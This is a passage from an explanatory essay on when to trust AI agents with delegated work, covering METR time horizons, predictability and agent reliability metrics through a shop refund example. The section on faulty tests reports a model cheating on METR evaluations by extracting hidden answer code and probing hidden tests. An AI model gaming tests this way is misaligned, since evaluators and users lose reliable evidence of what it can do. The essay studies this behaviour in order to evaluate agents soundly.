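Dependence between failures also weakens the case for having one agent check another. If two agents each get 5 per cent of requests wrong and their failures are independent, both will be wrong on one request in 400. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying the two rates is justified only with evidence that the failures are independent.

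An agent's record can become unrepresentative when the mix of tasks changes. Of the shop's 1,000 requests, 100 involved a dispute or a foreign currency. If a sale abroad raised that number to 300 per 1,000, in the same proportions, the overall success rate would fall from 0.958 to 0.914, below the threshold for leaving the agent unchecked, even though the agent was no worse at any kind of request. An owner who tracked the success rate for each kind could foresee the fall, while one who had only the average would probably blame the agent.

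How failures are discovered can also distort the record. Customers complain when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, but few report a refund it should not have paid. If the owner counts complaints, she will therefore miss many of the expensive errors, so she should check a random sample of decisions instead. She also needs to count the requests, since five known mistakes in 50 requests are a much worse record than five in 5,000.

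### METR's time horizons

A delegator who has no record of her own of an agent's performance may look to published tests. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the best-known measures of what AI agents can do, METR's time horizon, which expresses benchmark results in terms of human work. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as the human time rises. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent success rate.

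A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent works. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the task, as a freelancer might be, and someone who already knew the project would probably need less time.

METR's curve has the form p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, METR's original suite of tasks gave a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. A delegator who needs 80 per cent of results to be right must therefore hand over tasks less than a tenth as long as one who accepts 50 per cent. The two horizons imply that b is about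 0.58. On the same curve, the model would reach the refund owner's 92.5 per cent only on tasks that take a person about 4 minutes, and 99 per cent only on tasks of about 7 seconds.

Those last two figures require extending the curve too far to be reliable. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort it. The curve may also have the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely increases as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Opus 4.5's 80 per cent horizon lies in this flat part of the curve, where a small change in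 success rate can correspond to a large change in task length. Shortening a half-hour task to three minutes might therefore do little to improve the model's chance of success.

METR finds that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at very similar rates, and expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. If so, someone who requires higher reliability before delegating mainly has to wait longer. Opus 4.5's 50 and 80 per cent horizons are about 3.4 doublings apart. METR estimated in January 2026 that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the 80 per cent horizon would be about 15 months behind.

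Each estimate is very uncertain. On the original suite, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon ran from under 2 hours to 21 hours. In January METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and Opus 4.5's estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from just under 3 hours to about 12. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55 per cent and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, although the models had not changed. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it thought would take them 8 hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest.

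Stronger models are harder to measure because METR can determine a model's horizon only if its suite contains enough tasks that the model fails, and recent models fail few. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for the later Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

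### What the horizons leave out

The choice of tasks matters more to most delegators than the width of the interval. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are so contrived, and the people who did them so few and unrepresentative, that the measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers. He draws partly on METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work: computers can score every task automatically, none involves dealing with another autonomous agent, and few penalise mistakes. All three differences matter for refunds, because the right decision is sometimes a matter of judgement, the customer may argue or lie, and a wrong payment may be impossible to recover. Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours therefore does not show that it could settle refund requests, even though a person can settle most of them in a few minutes.

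Witkin's conclusion is too sweeping, since time horizons can be used to compare models on one broad kind of technical task, though they are much weaker evidence about other kinds. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, often with less robust data. METR concludes that horizons have also grown exponentially in other domains, but from very different levels, and expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when judges assessed the whole result than when a program scored it.

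*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving quickly but remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

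Evidence from actual use supports this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of research tasks that AI can complete. He also finds that at OpenAI, the gap between forecast and actual length at 80 per cent success widened between June and October 2026. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation rather than from METR's measurements, but Naam also blames the tests, because tasks that a computer can score tend to be more clear-cut than real work.

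### Faulty tests

A test can also misestimate an agent's success rate on the tasks it contains. Suppose the owner tests her agent on old requests and uses a program to mark its decisions. If the program marks a share m of right decisions as wrong and a share w of wrong decisions as right, an agent with success rate p will score p(1 − m) + (1 − p)w on average. If the program passes half of all wrong decisions, an agent with a true rate of 0.85 scores 0.925 and appears good enough to leave unchecked. If it instead rejects one right decision in twenty, an agent with a true rate of 0.95 scores about 0.90, and the owner keeps checking it unnecessarily. In either case, adding more test requests would make her more confident in the wrong figure without correcting it.

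Even careful testers make such mistakes. When METR revised its suite in January, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the description, the human completion time or both for another 53. It generally removed or changed a task because the description was confusing, the scoring contained errors or an agent could easily score well without doing the task as intended.

An agent can also exploit a faulty test. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

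METR's estimate of the model's 50 per cent horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not regard any of the three values as a robust measurement. The first may be too low as a measure of ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. The second lacks data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The third gives the model credit for work it did not do. METR turned to the long-term trend and to other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art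 in software and research tasks.

A delegator who wants honest work should count cheating as failure, since she would not accept the result. Even then, the score may not carry over to her own tasks. For example, a refund agent might find the right answers in a hidden column of the owner's test file, but a real customer's request would have no such column. The owner should therefore read some of the agent's successful attempts as well as its failures, to see how it reached its decisions.

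## What makes an agent predictable, and what that is worth

An owner who knows an agent's success rate can estimate how many of the next hundred requests it will probably get right, but not which ones. If she could predict the failures, she could handle those requests herself and stop checking the rest. Whether she can predict them depends on what she knows as well as on the agent.

### Predictable to whom

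How predictable an agent is depends on what the observer knows about it. Suppose the refund agent gets every request involving a gift voucher wrong and every other request right. An owner who has noticed this can predict each failure. Her new clerk, who knows only that the agent gets 15 in 100 requests wrong, cannot predict which ones.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes the subject as a field of research, formally defines an agent's unpredictability relative to a set of possible predictors, limited by the data, computing power or other resources they can use. The agent's unpredictability is the average error of the best predictor in that set. When a result is either right or wrong, one suitable measure of error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). The clerk does best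 by forecasting 0.85 for every request, which gives an average error of 0.85 × 0.15² + 0.15 × 0.85², or 0.1275. The owner forecasts 0 for voucher requests and 1 for the others, so her error is 0.

The paper illustrates predictability with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have the same average performance, 62.5 per cent. The first does worse as roads get more winding, and the second does worse as fog thickens. Predicting the third and fourth requires knowing both the road and the fog, and simple formulas based on these two factors fail for the last two systems. A passenger who has seen only the weather forecast could therefore judge when to use the second system, but not the first.

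An observer may fail to predict an agent because she has seen too little of it or because it behaves randomly. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) takes this distinction from research on uncertainty, which calls the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatory. Someone who understands dice perfectly still cannot predict a throw. More records would help the clerk find the voucher pattern, but they would not help if the agent's errors were random. An owner who has looked for a pattern and found none cannot be sure whether she has seen too few records or the errors are random.

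### Four things to foresee

Someone who delegates a task to an agent may want to predict its average result, its result in a particular case, the steps it will take, or the limits it will stay within. They can often predict one of these without being able to predict the others.

The agent's average success rate is usually the easiest thing to predict. If it succeeds 85 per cent of the time and the requests are independent, there is a 95 per cent chance that it will get between about 828 and 872 of the next 1,000 right. That is enough for the owner to plan her staff's hours, but to decide whether to check a particular request, she needs to predict the result of that request. Sometimes she can do so before the agent starts, and sometimes only after seeing its proposed decision. The later prediction comes in time only if the agent doesn't pay as soon as it decides.

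Someone who can predict an agent's steps may not be able to predict its result. The refund agent might always look up the sale, read the rule and ask for a photograph, in that order, and still be wrong whenever the photograph is fake. Predicting the steps is useful mainly for supervision, because the owner can notice when the agent skips one.

Limits concern what the agent will not do, whatever else happens. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI, gives the example of a novice playing a powerful chess program. He cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, but he knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. The owner can be just as sure that her agent will not pay more than $100 on a request if the payment system refuses larger sums. Her confidence then depends on the payment system, and she would lose that confidence if the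 agent gained another way to pay.

### Determinism, transparency and competence

A deterministic system always does the same thing in exactly the same circumstances, but an observer may still be unable to predict it. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* shows this with a ball bouncing off round discs. The ball follows fixed laws, but nobody can aim it perfectly, and each bounce magnifies the error. If each bounce multiplied the error by five, ten bounces would multiply it by nearly ten million. A refund agent could similarly give the same answer every time it received the same message, but a different answer if the customer wrote "broken on arrival" instead of "arrived broken".

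A contributor to Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011) describes prediction as knowing a shortcut to a process's outcome, and argues that most processes have none. Without a shortcut, the owner of a deterministic agent could still learn its decision by running it on a copy of the request, but she wouldn't learn whether the decision was right.

A system can be partly random and still predictable in the ways that matter. An agent might choose its greeting at random from a list of five but always pay the correct amount. One person interviewed by Schuff and colleagues said they would trust a system that behaved randomly only if the randomness was controlled, as in a program that picks from a fixed set of pictures.

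An agent is transparent if people can see how it reaches its decisions. An agent that approves every refund is completely transparent, and its owner can foresee every decision. But to know which approvals are wrong, she has to judge each request herself, which is the work she wanted to delegate. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes this point about a classifier that gives every item the same label. An opaque agent can still have foreseeable failures. If the owner knows that her agent fails on vouchers, she can keep them away from it without knowing why it fails.

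Explanations may also make people feel that they can predict a system without helping them do it. Schuff and colleagues tested this with 200 participants and a simple program that added up scores for the words in a restaurant review to judge whether it was positive. Participants saw 20 reviews with the program's decisions, then predicted its decisions on new sentences. Some also saw how much each word had counted, as coloured highlighting or a bar chart. Highlighting made people feel better able to predict the program than bar charts did, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. Neither format showed whether a word counted for or against the review, so a fuller explanation might have improved their predictions.

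Two more groups of 25 people saw versions of the program with random noise added to the word scores. They predicted its decisions significantly less well than people who saw the version without noise, but did not rate it significantly less predictable. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a modest drop in the ratings. Still, the result suggests that an owner who feels she knows what an agent will do should test that feeling by writing down some forecasts and counting how many come true.

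Predictability is also different from competence, because an agent that always fails is perfectly predictable. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) uses the same observation to separate predictability from reliability, which it defines as the extent to which a system does or does not fail. A fairly competent agent can be hard to predict, for example if it gets 85 per cent of requests right and its errors follow no pattern.

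However, an agent's predictability depends partly on its competence. If an agent succeeds 99 per cent of the time, an observer who can't tell which requests will fail can forecast 0.99 for every request and still get a Brier score of 0.0099, where lower is better. The same observer does worst with an agent that succeeds half the time, when the best available forecast of 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. A very able agent's results are therefore predictable because it is able, and the difference between competence and predictability matters most for agents of middling ability.

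### What foresight is worth

The owner can measure the value of predictability by comparing three agents, using the same payoffs as before: 10 for a correct decision, −40 for an unnoticed failure, 3 for a perfect check and 0 for doing the work herself. She cannot foresee any of agent A's failures. With agents B and C, she can recognise every request that would fail before handing it over, without reducing her payoff.

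| Agent | Success rate | Failures recognisable beforehand | Owner's best policy | Value per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | No | Check every decision | 5.5 |
| B | 0.85 | Yes | Settle the failures herself, check nothing | 8.5 |
| C | 0.70 | Yes | Settle the failures herself, check nothing | 7.0 |

Agents A and B are equally competent, but B is worth 3 more per request than A because it makes a check that costs 3 unnecessary. Agent C fails twice as often as A but is still worth 1.5 more per request than A. An agent with unforeseeable failures would need a success rate of 0.94 to be worth as much as C, and at that rate the owner would stop checking it. It would need a rate of 0.97 to be worth as much as B.

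C's advantage depends on the cost of checking. If a check cost less than 1.5, A would be the better choice, because the owner could find its failures cheaply afterwards. Foresight would be worth more if checks were less reliable. If they caught only 70 per cent of failures, A's value would fall to 3.7, while B's and C's values would stay the same because the owner does not check them. Foresight is worth less when competence is very high or very low. At a success rate of 0.99, recognising every failure beforehand would add only 0.4 per request, because there are few failures to avoid.

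An owner can rarely predict every failure, but a warning sign can still be useful if it is accurate enough. Suppose that an agent gets 85 of 100 requests right, and that it writes an unusually long message for 12 of the 15 it gets wrong and 10 of the 85 it gets right. It then succeeds on 75 of the 78 requests with shorter messages, or 96 per cent, so the owner can leave those unchecked and check the other 22. She earns an average of 6.64 per request. If only 9 of the failures came with long messages, she would earn 5.53, hardly more than the 5.5 she gets by checking everything. With only 8, the sign would be useless, because the requests with shorter messages would no longer be safe enough to leave unchecked.

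Agent B is worth 8.5 to an owner who knows its pattern of failure, but an owner who doesn't has to treat it like A and gets 5.5. A developer who finds and publishes the pattern can therefore make an agent more valuable without improving it. But if fraudsters discover before the owner does that the agent mishandles vouchers, they will send it more voucher claims, and its success rate will fall.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* compares two AI agents from a competition on navigation tasks in a simulated environment. Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much less predictable, and the paper suggests that Juohmaru could be the better choice. The paper also reports an experiment with four versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on data-reformatting tasks. A separate program used features of the task and the model to estimate the chance of success. Rejecting tasks with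 an estimated chance of success below 1 per cent avoided 46 per cent of the failures and lost only 1.5 per cent of the correct answers.

The paper uses "validity envelope" to mean the conditions in which an observer can expect good results from an agent. Agent C's owner knows its whole envelope and delegates only inside it. An agent that often fails can therefore be worth using if its owner knows where it fails and can do that part of the work another way.

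### The boss who shoots the messenger

Earlier writers tended to equate trust with predictability, but Mayer and colleagues argue that predictability is not enough for trust. If the two were the same, they say, people would trust anyone who consistently ignored their needs and acted out of self-interest. They give the example of a boss who predictably punishes staff for bringing bad news.

The staff can predict what their boss will do, but it is bad for them, so the example shows that predictability is not enough for trust. It does not show that trust is possible without predictability. Mayer and colleagues base trust on an expectation that the other party will do a particular thing, and nobody can reasonably expect that of someone whose conduct they cannot foresee at all.

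In Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula for trust, a component can be necessary without being sufficient. They calculate the degree of trust by multiplying the strengths of four beliefs, each between 0 and 1: that the other party has the opportunity to do the task, is able to do it, intends to do it and will persist in that intention. Persistence is a kind of predictability, since it excludes people who change their minds or are naturally erratic. The boss scores close to 1 for persistence but close to 0 for any intention to hear bad news calmly, so the product is close to 0. A colleague who scores 1 for opportunity and intention, 0.95 for ability and 0.7 for persistence gets a product of about 0.67, with most of the shortfall due to his unsteadiness. The structure of the formula fits the example well, although it assumes that the four beliefs are independent, which they may not be.

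Being able to predict the boss also helps his staff, even though it doesn't make them trust him. Suppose he punished only half of those who brought bad news. If he chose them at random, cautious employees might never tell him anything, but if he punished only those who came before lunch, employees could wait until the afternoon. They would then be like an owner who knows which requests to keep from agent B.

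Mayer and colleagues add that someone may behave well and predictably only because of outside controls, and that others might be unwilling to be vulnerable to him without them. An owner deciding whether to use an agent today need not know whether its good conduct comes from the agent or from the controls around it, as long as the controls stay in place, but she does need to know before she removes them. No record of conduct under tight control can settle whether the agent would be willing to use its ability for her without those controls.

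### The chess master

A delegator can sometimes foresee a result without foreseeing the steps that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky examines his belief that Garry Kasparov, a former world chess champion, is better than an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to expect different moves from the two. In any position, he would guess that either player would choose the move that looked best to Yudkowsky himself. But he expects Kasparov to win if they play each other.

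Yudkowsky can foresee Kasparov's win because he knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve and believes he can achieve it. In his everyday example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky does not know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive. That confidence requires him to believe that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city.

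An observer who thinks about an agent more capable than himself becomes less sure of its exact actions and surer of their final outcome. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, could play at least as well by making those moves himself. Its programmers therefore had to give up the ability to predict its moves in order to build a program that could beat them.

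Random behaviour is also hard to predict, but in a different way. Arbital describes a hypothetical chess opponent called RandomBlue. In each position, a human player assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The player is then exactly as unsure of RandomBlue's next move as of Deep Blue's, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a much better chance against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move he thought unlikely, he should suspect that it found something he missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

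A surprising step by the refund agent is similarly ambiguous. If it asks for a photograph of the kettle's box, it may have spotted a sign of fraud, or it may be confused. The owner can't tell which from the step alone, so she has to rely on what she knows of the agent's record in similar cases.

Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that there is nothing special about foreseeing an outcome without the steps. A pinball is sure to end up in the hole at the bottom, whatever path it takes, and a thermostat will keep a room at 20°C although nobody knows when it will turn on the heating. As another reader replied, knowing the chances at each bounce is enough to work out where the pinball will end up. Kasparov's case is different, because RandomBlue shows that a weak player's guesses at each chess move are not enough to work out who will win. The thermostat is a better parallel, since it does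 whatever brings the room to the set temperature. It suggests that a system doesn't need great intelligence for us to foresee the outcome this way, as long as we know its goal and have good evidence that it reaches it. In Kasparov's case, that evidence is his record of beating strong players.

The thought experiment implies that someone who delegates to an agent more capable than herself should look for evidence about its goal, its ability and its knowledge of the situation, rather than insist on predicting its steps. If she allowed only the steps she would have chosen herself, she would limit the agent to her own level of ability. The same applies when one agent delegates to a more capable one.

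In simple tasks, the owner can still expect to foresee the agent's steps. According to Arbital, Vingean uncertainty may disappear in a very simple, closed domain where the observer already knows the best play, as most adults do in noughts and crosses. An ordinary refund for a broken kettle is almost as simple, so if the agent takes an unexpected route, the owner should suspect a mistake sooner than a brilliant idea.

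The reasoning also fails when success is not clearly defined. The rules of chess define winning, so Yudkowsky knows exactly what Kasparov is trying to do. A shop owner who tells an agent to "keep customers happy" has not defined success clearly. The agent might pursue high ratings by paying every doubtful claim. A more capable agent would make her more confident that the ratings would rise, but not that the shop would benefit.

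Side effects cause trouble even when the goal is clear. The passenger can predict that he will reach the airport, but not whether his friend will speed or run a red light. This hardly matters in chess, because a player can affect little except the position of the pieces. An agent with access to email, customer records and a bank account has many more ways to reach its goal, and its delegator may object to some of them. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests. Someone who knew only that the model was capable and aimed to pass could have predicted a high score but not how the model would get it. A delegator who gives up predicting an agent's steps therefore has more need to predict which limits it will keep.

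### When surprise is wanted

In creative work, people often want to be surprised. Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019) describe a creative outcome as "implausible utility", which makes surprise part of creativity. One person interviewed by Schuff and colleagues wanted AI to be "just unpredictable enough and in the right way". Even if predictability is a virtue in other agents, it seems to be the wrong one for an agent that writes stories or advertisements.

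Much of this objection disappears because a delegator may want to foresee only some features of what the agent produces. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* discusses a request for an original, even surprising, marketing speech. The client wants to know in advance that the speech will follow the outline, contain nothing offensive and persuade its audience, but does not want to know the words. Similarly, the owner might want her agent to vary its apologies to customers, but never to promise a refund that the rules forbid.

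Randomness alone does not produce the kind of surprise people want. In *Futility of Chaos*, Yudkowsky and Grognor reject the idea that artistic creativity comes from noise in the brain. RandomBlue is evidence for their view, since its random chess moves are as hard to predict as Deep Blue's but much worse. In discussing Ada Lovelace's claim that computers cannot originate anything, Delacroix (2021) distinguishes the learning a machine needs to operate on its own from the learning it would need to be creative. A machine could therefore surprise its users often without being creative.

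Part of the objection still holds, because it is hard to predict how good original work, such as a slogan, will be. But a delegator who can easily discard bad drafts, like the programmer with tests, needs only one good draft, and variety improves her chances of getting it. If each draft has a one in five chance of being excellent, ten independent drafts give her an 89 per cent chance of at least one excellent slogan. An agent that wrote the same slogan ten times would leave her chance at 20 per cent.

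## How consistent agents are and how well they foresee their failures

The owner can try to predict which requests her agent will get wrong by studying its past results or asking it how confident it is. Past results help only if the agent performs similarly each time, and stated confidence helps only if it tends to be lower when the agent is wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured both qualities in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

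The researchers took four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have to plan for failure, and divided them into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Outcome, kinds of action, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Faulty tools, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
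| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

"Predictability" here means the quality of an agent's stated confidence, not how well an observer can foresee what the agent will do. Engineers usually define "reliability" as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think agents' tasks and conditions are still too open-ended for that definition, so they use the word for an average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

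### The tests

Rabanser and colleagues tested the models on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 questions from GAIA, a larger test of general AI assistants. These questions require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The second set came from τ-bench, in which simulated airline customers ask an agent to change, cancel or refund bookings, and the agent has to follow the airline's rules while it edits a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

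Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times under identical conditions. They also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reword each task five times the way people really type, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs they changed the names and formats of data or made tools fail at random. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores. The newest model it covers is Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released in May 2026. The researchers found that agents could reach GAIA's answers in a file in their working directory and on public websites. Before the final tests, they blocked access to both and installed a missing software component that had made agents fail every task involving a spreadsheet. Such a fault makes an agent look perfectly consistent on the affected tasks because it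 fails them every time.

### Outcome consistency

For each task, let p be the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. The task scores (2p − 1)², which is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half succeed and half fail. Outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks. (An earlier version of the paper gave 0 to every task with mixed results, however lopsided, until four readers noticed the mistake.)

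Suppose two refund agents both succeed 80 per cent of the time. One has a 0.8 chance of success on every request, so over many runs it scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36, for consistency. The other always gets the same 80 per cent of requests right and the rest wrong, so it scores 1.

Both agents are worth 5 per request to an owner who checks every decision. If she learns which requests the steady agent fails and settles those herself, its value rises to 8. She can't do that with the erratic agent, but she can run it twice on each request and check only when the two decisions differ. If the runs are independent, they agree at most 68 per cent of the time, and a decision they agree on is right at least 94 per cent of the time, so she can leave it unchecked. This raises the agent's value to about 5.44, less the cost of the second run. Running the steady agent twice wouldn't help her find its failures,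 because it would make the same decision both times.

The erratic agent also treats identical customers differently. Rabanser and colleagues imagine one that approves a refund in three of five attempts and denies it in the other two. They point out that the company could face legal liability and reputational damage.

A small number of runs makes an agent look more consistent than it is, because short series often come out the same by chance. The erratic agent would average 0.49 over five runs and 0.57 over three. This matters because the published τ-bench scores fit three runs per task, not five. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page gives an accuracy of 79.5 per cent, which matches 62 successes in 78 attempts (three runs of 26 tasks) but no number of successes in 130 attempts (five runs).

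GPT-5.5's outcome consistency on τ-bench is 0.829. With three runs per task, this means it had mixed results on 5 of the 26 tasks. Of the other 21, it must have solved 18 or 19 every time and failed 2 or 3 every time. The owner of such an agent could learn a good deal from its record.

GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released about four months earlier, has a score of 0.795 on Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, which suggests it had mixed results on six tasks. Its accuracy was only 60.3 per cent, so the newer model was much more accurate, but the difference in consistency amounts to one task.

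A weak agent can be consistent too. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from March 2024, succeeded in only 20.5 per cent of its attempts but scored 0.761 for outcome consistency, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page. Most of that consistency came from tasks it failed every time.

GPT-5.5 was less consistent on GAIA's more open-ended tasks, with a score of 0.60 on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. With five runs per task, this means that two runs of the same task ended differently about a quarter of the time. Google's models improved more clearly on GAIA, from 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.83 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google. Rabanser and colleagues describe outcome consistency as low across all models. That seems too harsh for the best of these scores, but they are right that new models do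 not reliably improve on both sets of tasks.

### Steps and costs

Agents tend to choose similar kinds of action in each run but vary their order. Suppose the refund agent looks up the sale, reads the rule, asks for a photograph and pays. In another run it swaps the first two steps. The two runs contain the same actions, so they score 1 for kinds of action. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits, and each has four steps, so the runs score 1 − 2/4, or 0.5, for order. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.82 for kinds of action and 0.61 for order.

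Taking the steps in a different order may be harmless, as it is here, but it makes the agent harder to supervise. A clerk who checks each refund against a standard sequence would raise many false alarms. The variation matters more if the agent sometimes pays before reading the rule.

Resource use also varies between runs. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for resource consistency on GAIA, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly half the average. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

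### Rewording, faults and broken rules

Customers rarely word a request the same way twice, so the agent's owner also needs to know whether rewording affects the result. Rabanser and colleagues divide the agent's success rate on reworded tasks by its rate on the originals, and cap the ratio at 1. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.69 because its success rate fell from 46.7 per cent to about 32 per cent. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.88, with a fall from 79.2 per cent to about 70 per cent. Some of the loss may have occurred because GPT-4o, which reworded the tasks, dropped information it was supposed to preserve.

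GPT-5.5 scored 0.91 on GAIA and 1.00 on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues think τ-bench is more forgiving because it allows few valid actions, whereas an agent that slightly misreads a GAIA question may begin an entirely different web search. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.84 there. If the owner measured a success rate of 0.95 on neatly written requests, the same proportional loss would reduce it to about 0.80 on real messages, and she would leave the agent's decisions unchecked when she should be checking them all.

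Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed, but the test was mild. Each tool call had a 20 per cent chance of a fault. According to the published procedure, the testing software then made up to three recovery attempts, each more likely to succeed than the last, so only about 2 per cent of calls still failed. High scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent could cope with a long outage, such as an order database being down all afternoon.

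The safety measure used GPT-4o to check the records of each task for broken rules, such as a failure to verify a customer's identity. GPT-5.5 broke at least one rule in about 6 per cent of τ-bench tasks, and Claude 3 Haiku in about 64 per cent. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations in every model. These rates depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which may be wrong.

### Three ways to score confidence

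An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues group results by stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the calibration error. They subtract it from 1, so a higher score is better.

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie usually counted as half. Statisticians call this AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means every success has a higher stated confidence than every failure.

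The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and result, depends on both qualities. Rabanser and colleagues use 1 minus this score as the overall predictability score.

Suppose three refund agents each get 85 of 100 requests right. One always states 85 per cent confidence. The other two state higher confidence on 78 requests and get 75 of them right, and state lower confidence on the other 22 and get 10 right. The last two columns show what each agent is worth per request if the owner believes its stated confidence, and if she instead uses its past results at each level of confidence.

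| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | 1 − Brier score | Value if she believes it | Value if she uses its record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 85% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| 96% or 45% | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 6.64 | 6.64 |
| 99% or 94% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 2.50 | 6.64 |

The agent that always states 85 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the owner choose what to check. The agent that states 99 or 94 per cent is dangerous if she believes it, because both figures are above the 92.5 per cent at which she stops checking. But once she has compared its statements with its results, she can treat "94 per cent" as a warning. The agent is then worth as much as the calibrated one in the middle row, although it has the lowest Brier-based score of the three. A delegator can therefore use records to correct for poor calibration, but she can't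 use an agent's confidence to rank cases if it gives them all the same number.

### How well agents rate their own work

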